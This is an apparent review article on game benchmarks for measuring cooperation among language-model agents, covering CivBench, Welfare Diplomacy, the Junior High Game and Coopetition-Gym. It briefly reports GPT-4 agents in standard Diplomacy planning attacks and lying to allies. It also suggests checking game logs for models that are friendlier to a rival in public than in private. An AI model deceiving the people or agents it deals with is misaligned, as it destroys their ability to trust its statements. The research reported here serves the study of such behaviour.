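An eight-player game takes about a day to run and has one winner, so a typical player wins one game in eight. A researcher would need about 150 games with each player to distinguish a typical player from one that wins twice as often, at the same false-positive and false-negative rates as before.

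Chen and colleagues therefore trained statistical models on the 307 games and 244 others without language models to estimate, at every turn, each player's chance of winning the game. The inputs included each player's technology, population, military strength, votes and friendships, mostly relative to the other players. The researchers tried seven kinds of model and chose a small neural network that considers all eight players together, so that their chances add up to 1. They then checked the estimates in three ways.

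*Predictive validity* is whether the estimates match who eventually wins. Chen and colleagues tested each estimator on games left out of its training. Given a random turn from an eventual winner and one from an eventual loser, the chosen network gives the winner the higher chance of winning 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the game's own score and 50% for guessing. The game's score works well mainly for military victories, since players who win in other ways often don't have the highest score. The network's estimates also became more accurate as games went on, as they should.

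The estimates mostly had *construct validity*, meaning that they depended on things that plausibly help a player win. In the simplest estimator, a player's estimated chance of winning fell as it lagged behind the leader in technology or social policies, and rose with its share of the total score. Some results were odd. A greater share of scientific output slightly lowered the estimate, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlap between the inputs. Measures of war had little effect on the network's estimates, even in games won by conquest. They argue that the score already reflects military success, and that a snapshot of one turn misses the momentum of a campaign.

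*Convergent validity* is whether different estimators agree. The seven produced very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.925 (1 would be perfect agreement). This suggests that the rankings depend little on which of the seven is used, but all seven learned from the same games and used much of the same information, so they could make the same mistakes.

The researchers combined the estimates over each game, giving later turns more weight, and compared players across games to produce a rating. In about a quarter of the games, the winner was not the player who had been strongest throughout, so the researchers corrected the standings to put the winner first. The correction did not change the top ten places.

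### How the models did

Chen and colleagues set the built-in AI's rating at 1500. As a floor, they also tested a player with most of its strategy switched off, which picked technologies and policies at random, and it scored 1339. The models with the largest reported changes between the two versions were these:

| Model | Full report | Summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
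| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

No model consistently beat the built-in AI, though every version beat the random player. Four versions were statistically indistinguishable from the built-in AI: Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax with summaries, and Sonnet with the full report. Sonnet's result rests on only 28 games because it was expensive to run. The built-in AI is a demanding opponent that has been developed for more than a decade. All seven models are from before April 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

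The summaries helped some models and harmed another, so the ratings measure a model together with its setup. A ranking based on only one version would have put Sonnet well above or well below Kimi, depending on which version was used.

The models also had distinct habits that a record of wins and losses would not have shown. Sonnet spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory with the full report and 78% with the summaries. Most models changed their goal two to six times a game, usually when they were losing, while the built-in AI changed its goal about 20 times.

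### What CivBench leaves out

The benchmark is practical because the built-in AI handles most of the play. That avoids the problem Qi and colleagues found, but it limits what the results can show. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of 161 points means that even the random player would finish ahead of the built-in AI about 28% of the time. The built-in AI assisting the random player evidently made up for much of that player's bad strategy. A model also has to work out what a setting such as "offense = 75" will make the built-in AI do, so its rating partly reflects how well it uses the controls.

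CivBench measures strategic ability but measures almost nothing about cooperation. A model gets credit for making and keeping a pact only if the pact improves its chance of winning, and its rating rises if it profits from betrayal. Even the "diplomatic" victory has a single winner. Because the eight players' estimated chances of winning always add up to 1, no set of choices could make every player better off by this measure.

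The models also couldn't negotiate in words, since none of their controls let them message other players. In nearly 90% of Sonnet's games, both versions of Sonnet pursued science and reduced each other's chances by competing for the same victory. Two players who could talk might have chosen different goals or agreed to hold back a stronger rival.

The data might still be useful for studying cooperation. The game logs record each model's public and private attitudes toward its rivals, along with its reasons. A researcher could look for cases where a model is friendlier to a rival in public than in private, and check whether it then attacks that rival.

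### Cost and sparse results

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in a separate project, also called *CivBench*, and gave the agent control of the full game. Their agents play Civilization VI through 76 software tools that move units, manage cities and look up information. A game costs between $31 and $229 and takes two to eight hours. They report 23 complete games, each with one language model playing against the built-in opponents, and the models won three. As they acknowledge, 23 games are far too few to rank the four model families.

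Chen and colleagues' method was also expensive. They estimate that the language models cost $10,497 before discounts and that the work took nearly 53,000 hours of processor time. Some ratings stabilized after 20 to 30 games, but others kept changing until 50 or 60. Sonnet with the full report cost about $50 a game, compared with about $4 for DeepSeek.

Diplomacy is no longer too expensive for a well-funded laboratory to run often. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a test in which each model plays 20 games with negotiation, at a total cost of $15 for a small Mistral model and $250 for OpenAI's o3, or between $0.75 and $12.50 a game. At those prices, the roughly 400 games needed to detect a ten-point difference in how often two agents cooperate would cost between $300 and $5,000 for each agent.

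Results still vary widely from game to game. To reduce the variation, the model always plays France against the same opponents. This makes models easier to compare, but a model that does well as France might do badly as Austria, which has more neighbours to defend against.

Researchers can also learn more from each game by recording what happens during play. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language models in Diplomacy focus on the final result and pay less attention to the negotiations. The negotiations are more useful for studying cooperation, and each game contains many of them.

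### Unwilling or unable

The competence confound is harder to remove than the cost. Andrews and colleagues had their agents write down plans for the next five to ten turns, then checked whether the agents carried them out within ten turns. With half credit for partial completion, the three model families with enough data scored between 48% and 66%. One agent, for example, planned to found its second city but didn't. Some agents may have sensibly changed their plans rather than forgotten them, but the measure counts both as failures.

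The agents also missed information they needed. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns whether a rival was close to victory, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent never checked during that time.

Suppose an agent like this promises to send troops to an ally and the troops never arrive. It may have betrayed the ally, changed its mind for a good reason, or forgotten the promise. In a matrix game, keeping a promise takes a single move, so forgetting is a much less likely explanation.

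Researchers have tried to address this by selecting and assisting the players. Yao and colleagues tested models on basic Diplomacy skills before letting them into the full game, and allowed up to ten attempts to replace an illegal move. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports error rates of 6% to 14% and attributes them to using general chat models with no special training in the game. Screening removes the players that don't understand the rules, but the rest may still play badly once they have to negotiate. Yao and colleagues found that extensive social interaction could make OpenAI's o1 reason less coherently, even though it was a strong planner on its own.

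Better models will reduce this problem, and purpose-built systems already have. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning. But researchers who want to know how an ordinary language model treats its allies can't use Cicero instead, because its design is different.

### Cooperating against someone

Another weakness of standard Diplomacy as a social dilemma is that its total payoff is fixed. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy* scores a win as 1 and, if time runs out, divides 1 equally among the survivors. If all seven players made peace on the first turn, each would get a seventh, the same as if they fought for decades and all survived.

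Two allies can still face a dilemma between themselves. Suppose three players remain, and A and B have agreed to eliminate C. If one betrays the other, the traitor often wins, but C sometimes recovers. The made-up figures below illustrate this.

| What A and B do | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the alliance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A betrays B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both break the alliance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

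For A and B this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.7 by betraying a partner who cooperates, and the betrayed partner gets 0. Both prefer the half they get by cooperating to the third they get if both defect. But C does best when A and B fail to cooperate. Cooperation between two Diplomacy players harms the others, whereas two countries that cut their emissions benefit other countries as well. An agent that cooperates often in Diplomacy may therefore be good at forming alliances against outsiders, which is only weak evidence that it would contribute to something that benefits everyone. *Welfare Diplomacy* changes the scoring for this reason.

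Whether Civilization has the same problem depends on how researchers score it. If only victory counts, one player can succeed only if everyone else fails. Qi and colleagues describe their version as general-sum, and Terra Nova by default rewards things like larger cities and great monuments, which all six players can have at once. Two studies could use the same map and rules but give agents different reasons to cooperate.

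### How realistic are the large games?

Some supporters of Diplomacy do not claim that it closely resembles real politics. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy* calls it "a very abstract game", comparable to chess or checkers, despite its theme of armies and provinces. The paper says it is unlikely that anyone could reduce real situations to that level of abstraction. It makes this point when discussing possible misuse, to explain why a program that plays Diplomacy well would be of little use to a real general. The game's abstraction also limits what the program's behaviour can reveal about real negotiations.

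Civilization includes more of the world, but not always more accurately. Chen and colleagues warn that it treats each civilization as a single actor and presents history in military terms. They also caution against drawing broad conclusions from it about how well models would make real-world decisions. A government that wants to cut emissions has to persuade its own voters and industries, while a Civilization player just gives the order. Anyone who rejects the payoff matrix because it leaves out domestic politics would have to reject Diplomacy and Civilization too.

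## Changing Diplomacy's rules to create a social dilemma

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues change Diplomacy's scoring so that the total payoff is no longer fixed, but leave most of the game alone. Players earn points equal to the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they keep. All seven can do well by disarming, but a player who stays armed can then take the others' supply centres.

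### Three criteria for a test of cooperation

The researchers wanted a test of cooperation to meet three criteria, and they argue that standard Diplomacy fails all of them.

1. All players should be able to gain by working together, and each should have a selfish reason to do so. One way to meet this is for the game to have two Nash equilibria, one of which is better for some players and worse for none. Reaching the best outcomes should also take real skill at cooperating. In standard Diplomacy, nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.
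2. Playing well should depend more on cooperating with everyone than on betraying people or ganging up on them. In standard Diplomacy, even a loyal alliance works at the expense of the players outside it, so a skilled player probably puts much of its effort into deceiving and undermining others.
3. Players should disagree about which good outcome to choose, and risk a worse one if they cannot settle. The researchers call this a bargaining problem. The seven players of standard Diplomacy cannot face one together, because no outcome is worse for all of them, although smaller groups of players can.

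A game can be a social dilemma without meeting the third criterion. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has one obvious cooperative outcome, so its players have nothing to bargain over.

### The new rules

Welfare Diplomacy makes three changes:

- After each winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when someone owns 18 centres.
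- Each player tries to maximise its own points, and nobody wins.

Players may also disband units each winter. A player with five centres and five armies earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and no armies earns 5 points. But a neighbour that kept its armies can capture undefended centres, each worth a point a year for as long as the neighbour holds it. Players therefore have two motives to stay armed, greed and fear.

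Mukobi and colleagues also considered simpler ways to let the players' total score vary. One was to end the game after a set number of turns and score each player by the square root of its number of centres. Two players with four centres each would score 2 apiece. If one took three centres from the other, the attacker would score about 2.65 and the victim 1, so their total would fall from 4 to 3.65.

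That rule discourages conquest, but players could follow it without trusting anyone, by taking the unclaimed centres and then leaving their armies in place. In Welfare Diplomacy, each army lowers its owner's score by a point a year, so players can get the full benefit of peace only by giving up their defences.

### Six players on a toy board

The researchers proved their results for a board much smaller than the full map. Each player starts with one unit in a home province. Each home province connects to one neutral province, and all the neutral provinces connect to one another. Every province contains a supply centre, so a six-player board has 12 provinces and 12 centres.

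The players agree on a year to disarm. In the first year, each player moves its unit into the neutral province next to its home, which gives it two supply centres. Everyone then holds until the winter of the agreed year, disbands, and gives no more orders unless somebody cheats.

A player earns 2 − 1 = 1 point in each year before disarmament and 2 points in each year from then on. If the game lasts T years and the players disarm in year k, each earns

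(k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1

For a game of five years, this gives:

| Year of disarmament | Points for each player | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | no |
| 4 | 7 | yes |
| 5 | 6 | yes |

The six players share 60 points if they disarm immediately and 36 if they wait until the last winter, so the total varies. *Welfare Diplomacy* states in its main text that players who wait earn points only in the last round, which would give them 2 each, but its appendix uses the formula above, which follows from the rules and gives them 6 each.

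### How the players enforce the agreement

Waiting until the last winter to disband is the easiest plan to enforce. Every player has a unit in its neutral province, and a lone unit cannot push another out, so a player can gain only by disbanding early to collect an extra point. If one player does this in year 2, two of the others can take both of its centres in year 3 and keep a unit in its home province to stop it from rebuilding. The player who disbanded early then finishes with 3 points instead of the 6 it could have had.

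Once the other players have disarmed, they are defenceless, so a player that cheats by keeping its unit and building another can quickly capture two more centres. The others respond by building as many units as they can and moving back into their neutral provinces. They can then block the cheat's units, and they retake its centres when it leaves them empty. The cheat has to disband its units to earn many points, but it then loses the centres they were defending.

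This takes time, so the plan fails when players disarm in year T − 2. The table compares the points from keeping the agreement with those from betraying it, using the move sequences in the researchers' proof for a five-year game.

| Year of disarmament | Keeping the agreement | Betraying it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 1 + 0 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 8 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
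| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 7 |

If the others disarm in year 3, the cheat earns nothing that winter because it has two centres and two units. In year 4 it captures two more centres and disbands one unit, earning 3 points. In year 5 it disbands its other unit, earning 4 points, and the game ends before anyone can retaliate.

If the others disarm in year 2, they still have a year to take everything back. If they disarm in year 4, the cheat only has time to recover the 2 points it gave up by arming, so it gains nothing.

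A player may not carry out a threat of punishment, because punishing requires building units, and each unit lowers the player's score by a point a year. It may prefer to stay disarmed and let the others punish. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their agreements are therefore Nash equilibria but not necessarily subgame perfect.

### Deciding who gives way

To create a bargaining problem, the researchers add a seventh player whose home connects to one of the six existing neutral provinces. Two players now want the same neutral centre. If everyone disarms in the first winter of a five-year game, the player that takes the centre earns 10 points and the one that gives way earns 5.

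If neither player gives way, their units block each other. While this lasts, each has one centre and one unit and earns nothing. The choice resembles Chicken, since each wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. The researchers prove that either player could take the centre in an equilibrium, so the players have to negotiate who gets it. The only exception is a three-year game, in which the first winter falls in year T − 2.

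The proofs cover only these toy boards. Mukobi and colleagues expect some version of the first result to hold in the full game, but they have not shown it. One reason it might not hold is that all the neutral provinces on the toy board touch each other, so every player can reach a player who cheats within a year. On the full map, England cannot send an army to Turkey that quickly, so a distant player who cheats may have longer to profit.

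The researchers are also unsure how well lessons from Diplomacy transfer to real settings, although they consider their version an improvement on existing environments.

### What the 2023 models did

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models on the full map: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2. Each model played five games, controlling all seven countries in each. Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn.

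The researchers measured cooperation by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the seven players' average points per year (the seventh root of their product). For a given total, this score is higher when players share points more evenly. For two players, 5 points each gives a score of 5, but 9 and 1 give a score of only 3. If any player earns nothing, the score is zero.

In the best case, the players divide the 34 centres peacefully in the first year, and each country gets five except Italy, which gets four. They then disband all their units that winter, for a score of about 4.84.

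GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat a program that picked its orders at random. Many of the other agents did no better than the random program. Because random orders include disbanding units, an agent can collect some Welfare Points without meaning to cooperate, so comparing its score with random play is more informative than looking at the raw score.

The researchers checked competence by measuring how often a model's answers were in the right format, how often its orders were legal, and how many of the map's centres the players claimed. Most models did well, but a model can pass this check without knowing how to defend a province, so the check removes only part of the competence confound.

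The GPT-4 agents behaved similarly in all five games the researchers read. They claimed unoccupied centres, soon began to disband units, and never rearmed. They also gave way easily. In one game, Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, and Austria conceded as soon as Turkey objected. These games suggest that the agents hardly bargained, even though the game may contain bargaining problems.

Human Diplomacy players had expected something very different. The researchers described the rules on several online forums and asked how people would play. None of those who replied had tried the game, but they expected players to arm and expand at first, disarm later, and perhaps betray each other near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven would make an early agreement and keep it.

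### How much did the rules change?

GPT-4 took far fewer centres from other players in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game, where its agents also planned attacks and lied about them. One agent playing Austria told Russia it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarised zone while it prepared to move another army in.

The new scoring is a plausible cause of this difference, but the instructions also changed. Agents in Welfare Diplomacy read that they might do well to disband some forces if they had "strong peaceful alliances", and that Welfare Points were an investment in their citizens' welfare. Agents in the standard game received neither hint, so the wording may have caused some of the peacefulness.

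The researchers tried changing the prompts, and one variant renamed the points "Oppression Points". But they ran the full set of changes only on Claude Instant 1.2, which had scored lowest of all the models and never did as well as random play, so those runs are little help in explaining why GPT-4 disarmed. They tested fewer changes on larger models, and those either lowered welfare or made no difference.

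Welfare was much lower when agents could not communicate, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. The agents' basic competence stayed about the same, so the gain probably came from better coordination.

### An attacker among peaceful players

A model that cooperates with copies of itself may still be easy to exploit. To test this, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that worked in three stages:

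1. It began by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agents.
2. Once the others had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a program trained on standard Diplomacy without messages and started capturing centres.
3. Once an exploiter had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

The researchers had first tried simply instructing language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

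The researchers compared each exploiter's points with the average for the same country in peaceful games. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, but each gained less because they had to split it. The researchers also scored each pair by its less successful member.

The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers ran only one game for each country or pair. They then reported the best result from five countries or five pairs, which tends to overstate the typical gain. They acknowledge that their error bars are too narrow.

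The agents' messages and private reasoning give stronger evidence that the victims failed to defend themselves. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre and built three new units. France, which had one unit left, wrote to Germany that it was glad they were still coexisting peacefully. Austria noticed the aggression, called disarming a risk, and disbanded its last unit anyway. In another game, Russia took every Turkish centre, and Turkey still concluded that disbanding its army had maximised its points.

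These results show most features of a social dilemma. Players have a reason for greed, because a lone exploiter did better than it would have by cooperating. They also have a reason for fear, because an exploiter's victims could lose everything. And when all seven players were exploiters, their Nash welfare was lower than that of seven GPT-4 agents.

The results also show why high welfare is not enough evidence of stable cooperation. The agreements on the toy board hold because players punish cheats, but GPT-4's agents rarely prepared to punish anyone. They may have disarmed out of trust, without working out that it was safe.

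### Later uses of the game

Researchers have continued to use Welfare Diplomacy, but mostly to study other things. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its Diplomacy environment from Welfare Diplomacy and adds five other games, including StarCraft II and Civilization. It uses Diplomacy to measure planning, social reasoning and teamwork. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) still summarises Welfare Diplomacy by its original result, that agents achieve high welfare but can be exploited.

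*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. Seven copies of gemma-4-31B, a newer language model, played four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase. In some games, one group of countries wrote in English and the other in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model translated the messages between the groups.

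Meaningful messages raised Nash welfare compared with silence or random messages, which agrees with the 2023 result. Welfare stayed fairly stable across translators, but failed orders and clashes between units varied more.

Translators sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", an error especially relevant to this game. Games with more of these mistakes tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34), but average welfare was almost uncorrelated with the mistakes (−0.04). Mohammed and colleagues caution that these correlations do not establish causes. Still, the results suggest that researchers who look only at welfare could miss changes in how the players treat each other.

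Mohammed and colleagues did not add exploiters, so their games cannot show whether a 2026 model defends itself better than GPT-4 did. Their shorter games would also leave the 2023 exploiter little time to attack. It attacks only after the others have cut their forces to ten units, and it stops when two years remain, so in a four-year game it could attack only in the first two years.

### The cost of keeping the full map

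The new rules made Diplomacy a better test of general cooperation, but the game was still large. In most of the 2023 games, the prompts totaled more than three million tokens. Mukobi and colleagues give this as the reason they could run only five games per condition.

If results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of s, the average of n games has a standard error of s/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

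| Games per condition | Standard error | Tokens, at 3 million a game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45s | 15 million |
| 20 | 0.22s | 60 million |
| 80 | 0.11s | 240 million |

With five games for each of two models, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about twice as large as s. They could easily miss a smaller difference that still mattered. They also need a separate set of games for each new model, prompt or number of message rounds, so token use rises quickly. Testing six models with 20 games each would take about 360 million tokens, even without an exploiter.

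Donations can cover some of the cost. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which kept the standard rules, could run large-scale experiments because Cohere, OpenAI and OpenRouter donated credits for access to language models. Mohammed and colleagues ran only five games per setup, but comparing 15 combinations of language and translator still required 75 games.

Shorter games would save tokens, but they can change the dilemma. On the toy board, an agreement to disarm in year 2 holds in a five-year game but fails in a four-year game, because year 2 is then year T − 2, which leaves players too little time to punish a cheat.

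## Building a small game from a list of required properties

Welfare Diplomacy kept the map and most of the rules of a large game, so it still needs most of the resources that game takes to run. A designer can instead list the features of real societies that matter to the question and build the smallest game that has them all.

Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, built the Junior High Game this way. They were studying collective action, the ability to coordinate and work toward a common goal, and they listed six properties that a test of it should have:

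- Large and flexible strategy space: players often meet situations they have never seen, and can help or harm particular individuals and groups.
- Conflicting interests: the game is general-sum, so players' goals neither fully match nor fully clash.
- High interdependence: players need each other both to prosper, as in trade, and to remove common threats, as in war.
- Power asymmetry: some players can affect the society more than others, partly because of what happened earlier in the game.
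- Non-convergence: the society keeps changing, and no strategy is best regardless of what the others do.
- Scalability: the game works with tens to hundreds of players.

They argue that existing test games usually lack at least one of the required properties. In a public goods game, for example, players deal only with the group as a whole, so they cannot reward one member and punish another. Standard Diplomacy fails because it is zero-sum, though they acknowledge that Welfare Diplomacy may meet many of the requirements.

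### The rules of the Junior High Game

Each player tries to become popular. Every round, all players divide their tokens among three uses. Keeping a token adds a little to the player's own popularity and protects against attack. Giving a token raises the recipient's popularity and does nothing for the giver. Attacking with a token lowers the victim's popularity and raises the attacker's. Tokens from a popular player have a larger effect. Everyone can see each player's popularity, but players see only the tokens they send or receive.

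The published equations keep a running total of each player's influence on every other player. As long as nobody's popularity falls to zero, they reduce to a simple update:

new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × V

V is the value that a player gains this round, and it has three parts:

- 0.95 × the player's own popularity × the share of its tokens that it keeps
- 1.3 × the popularity of each player that gives to it × the share of tokens given
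- gains from its attacks, minus losses from attacks on it

An attack on an undefended player transfers 1.6 × the attacker's popularity × the share of tokens used. If the victim keeps tokens, the transfer is multiplied by 1 − D/A. D is the victim's popularity times the share of tokens it keeps, and A is the sum of each attacker's popularity times the share of tokens it uses against the victim. If D is at least as large as A, nothing is transferred and the attackers have wasted their tokens.

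### One round with two players

Suppose two players each have a popularity of 100 and put all their tokens to one use. The table gives their popularity after the round, with the row player first.

| | Other gives | Other keeps | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 106, 106 | 80, 125 | 48, 138 |
| **Keep** | 125, 80 | 99, 99 | 99, 80 |
| **Attack** | 138, 48 | 80, 99 | 80, 80 |

Each player carries over 80 points. If both give, each receives 0.2 × 1.3 × 100 = 26 points and finishes with 106. If both keep, each adds 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19 points and finishes with 99. If one keeps while the other gives, the keeper gets both amounts and finishes with 125, and the giver finishes with 80. A player that attacks a giver takes 32 points from it and also receives the gift, so the attacker finishes with 138 and the giver with 48.

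If giving counts as cooperation and keeping as defection, R = 106, P = 99, T = 125 and S = 80. These numbers meet the conditions for a social dilemma: 106 > 99, 106 > 80 and 2 × 106 > 125 + 80. Players have reason to keep out of both greed (125 > 106) and fear (99 > 80), so this part of the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The option to attack makes trusting the other player riskier, because the best reply to a player who gives is to attack rather than keep. But keeping beats giving whatever the other player does, and once neither player gives, keeping also beats attacking, so mutual keeping is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

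The stakes grow over many rounds. Two players who always give to each other gain 6% a round and reach about 321 after 20 rounds, while two who always keep lose 1% a round and fall to about 82.

An attack also changes what the players can do next, which never happens in an ordinary repeated matrix game. Suppose the attacker, at 138, attacks again and the victim, at 48, keeps all its tokens. The victim's defence is too weak, so it drops to about 19 while the attacker rises to 139, and another attack reduces the victim to zero. But if two allies of the victim, each at 100, had put all their tokens into attacking the attacker in that second round, the attacker would have fallen to about 75. A player that has been attacked once needs allies, which is the second kind of interdependence on the list.

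### Agents among people

Skaggs and colleagues wrote a program called CAB, for "community-aware behavior", to play the game. In each round, a CAB agent works out from past exchanges which players belong together, chooses the group it would like to be in, and spends its tokens to build up and protect that group. Each agent has 90 numerical settings, 30 for each of three conditions: poor, middling and rich. The researchers chose the values by simulating 200 generations of evolution, in which the more successful agents passed on their settings.

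They then recruited 24 experienced human players, who took part in groups of eight. Each person played three games and was paid in proportion to their final popularity. Each game had eight players, of whom two, four or six were CAB agents. There were six games with each number of agents, 18 in all, which gave 72 results for humans and 72 for agents.

Humans finished slightly more popular on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). The two groups still played quite differently, putting different shares of their tokens to each use.

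| Player | Keep | Give | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 15.8% | 75.8% | 8.4% |
| CAB agents | 37.1% | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Humans when poor | 23.6% | 64.2% | 12.2% |
| CAB agents when poor | 63.1% | 36.5% | 0.4% |

Humans also tended to finish either very popular or very unpopular, while the agents more often finished in the middle. Games with more agents had higher average popularity and less inequality. This is unsurprising given the rules, because an attack only moves popularity from one player to another, while a gift creates new popularity.

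The agents' peacefulness had a drawback. In one game, a human attacked another human who had both human and CAB friends. A human friend retaliated, but a CAB friend did not.

### Eight agents against two thieves

To study this weakness, Skaggs and colleagues ran simulations with two hostile programs called CATs ("Conspiring Autonomous Thieves"). A CAT keeps all its tokens in the first round to signal to other CATs, and the CATs then attack the weakest outsider together. Eight CAB agents faced two CATs for 30 rounds, with settings obtained in five ways. The table gives the average final popularity of each kind of player.

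| Source of the CAB agents' settings | CAB | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random settings, without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random settings, with thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Written by hand to avenge attacks on friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the handwritten settings, without thieves | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Evolved from the handwritten settings, with thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

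The agents that evolved without thieves were nearly wiped out. Those that evolved from random settings with thieves learned to keep all their tokens, which protected each of them but ended trade. (A player that starts at 100 and keeps everything for 30 rounds ends with about 74, so 71.5 is roughly what one would expect.)

The handwritten settings did far better than any that evolution found, and evolution eliminated them. Skaggs and colleagues attribute this to evolution rewarding individual success, which discouraged agents from attacking anyone. This looks like a second social dilemma inside the first, since each agent may do better by leaving the punishment to others, as in Welfare Diplomacy.

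The handwritten agents also help with the competence confound, because they show that CAB agents were capable of defending each other but had failed to learn it. A similar check would be much harder in Diplomacy, where somebody would have to write a good strategy by hand.

### Taking the payoffs from a theory

The Junior High Game puts all its properties into one set of rules, while *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) spreads its properties over 20 small games. Coopetition is a term from management research for relationships in which firms cooperate to create value and compete over who gets it. Pant and Yu took four mechanisms from that research (interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity), formalised each in its own technical report, and derived five games from each report.

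In every game, an agent's action is a single number, the amount of its resources it contributes. The main study used two to six agents and 40 to 200 steps. Because the payoffs come from explicit formulas, researchers can calculate or closely approximate the equilibrium and compare an agent's behaviour with it. Pant and Yu accept that this design makes their scenarios more stylised than those built on a commercial game engine, but they consider it a worthwhile trade-off for controlled games with known solutions.

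The interdependence coefficient shows how much can depend on a formula. It is the weight that one party puts on another's payoff, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as much as its own). The model of a joint venture that made LCD panels gives Sony a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung a weight of 0.64 on Sony's, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than Samsung did on Sony.

A researcher can train agents on their own payoffs alone, on their own payoffs plus these weighted ones, or on the group average. This choice can determine whether the game is a dilemma. If each player in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, adds half of the other's payoff to its own, then exploiting a cooperator (3 + 0) is worth the same as cooperating with one (2 + 1). This removes the greed. It also removes the fear, because both replies to a defector are worth 1.5. At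 any weight above a half, including both of the LCD weights, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so an agent that cooperates under such a reward has not overcome a dilemma.

Pant and Yu also compared four of their games with historical events. They set the parameters from archival records, and two analysts scored the simulated course of events against the actual one on a rubric of up to 60 items.

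| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Samsung and Sony's LCD venture | 59/60 |
| Apple's App Store | 48/55 |
| The Apache web server project | 52/60 |
| The Renault–Nissan alliance | 49/60 |

This is more than most game designers attempt, but it is a lenient test. The parameters and the rubric both come from the historical record of the same relationship, so a high score shows that the formulas can reproduce a known history, not that they would have predicted it. Pant and Yu advise readers who want results about populations to treat the cases as "existence proofs rather than as representative samples".

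### Board games without a single winner

Hobbyist designers have arrived at one property on these lists in a different way. *Cohabitive games* drop the usual rule that the player with the most points wins. *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* defines them as games in which one player's victory or defeat does not depend on the others', though players may still attack each other.

In *Release*, the designer mako yass (2024) published Optimal Weave, a prototype game meant for practising negotiation. Each player moves two characters around a map and changes the land. One player may score for forests and another for fields on the same land, and all players can see each other's goals. Players can make contracts, with penalties for breaking them. A turn should last no more than a minute, partly because real negotiators also run short of time and partly because players would otherwise do most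 of their thinking before the first move.

Comments on the release suggest that the game would need complete rules and comparable scores before anyone could use it for research. One reader could not find out whether two pieces may share a space or when players may make contracts. The designer had left such things open on purpose, so that other developers would think them through, and welcomed groups playing different versions. In an experiment this would be a serious problem, because two laboratories could report different rates of cooperation only because they had filled the gaps differently. Another player asked for a way to put the scores on a common scale. Without one, a researcher could not tell whether 12 points reflected good cooperation or easy goals, but such a scale is hard to devise when some goals are easier to reach than others. The only evidence that the game works is that a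 few players said they enjoyed it.

In the Junior High Game, human players earned money for their own popularity, so they had no financial reason to care about rank. But the process that evolved the CAB agents rewarded relative as well as absolute popularity, so an agent could pass on its settings partly by finishing ahead of others. This brings back some of the competition that the payment scheme had removed.

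### Rating a game against its target

A list of properties only records whether a game has each one. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) uses a finer scale. Britain's defence research laboratory had asked how ready game-playing AI was for military wargames, and the paper compares six families of test environments with wargames on 14 features, such as the number of possible actions, how much a player can see, the role of chance and the conditions for winning. It marks each feature green, amber or red for similarity.

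Two complex video games, StarCraft and Dota 2, were the closest overall. But a collection of much simpler games, in the style of 1980s arcade games, was closer on two features: the conditions for winning and the variety of scenarios. A researcher studying how agents adapt to a changed objective might reasonably prefer the arcade-style games.

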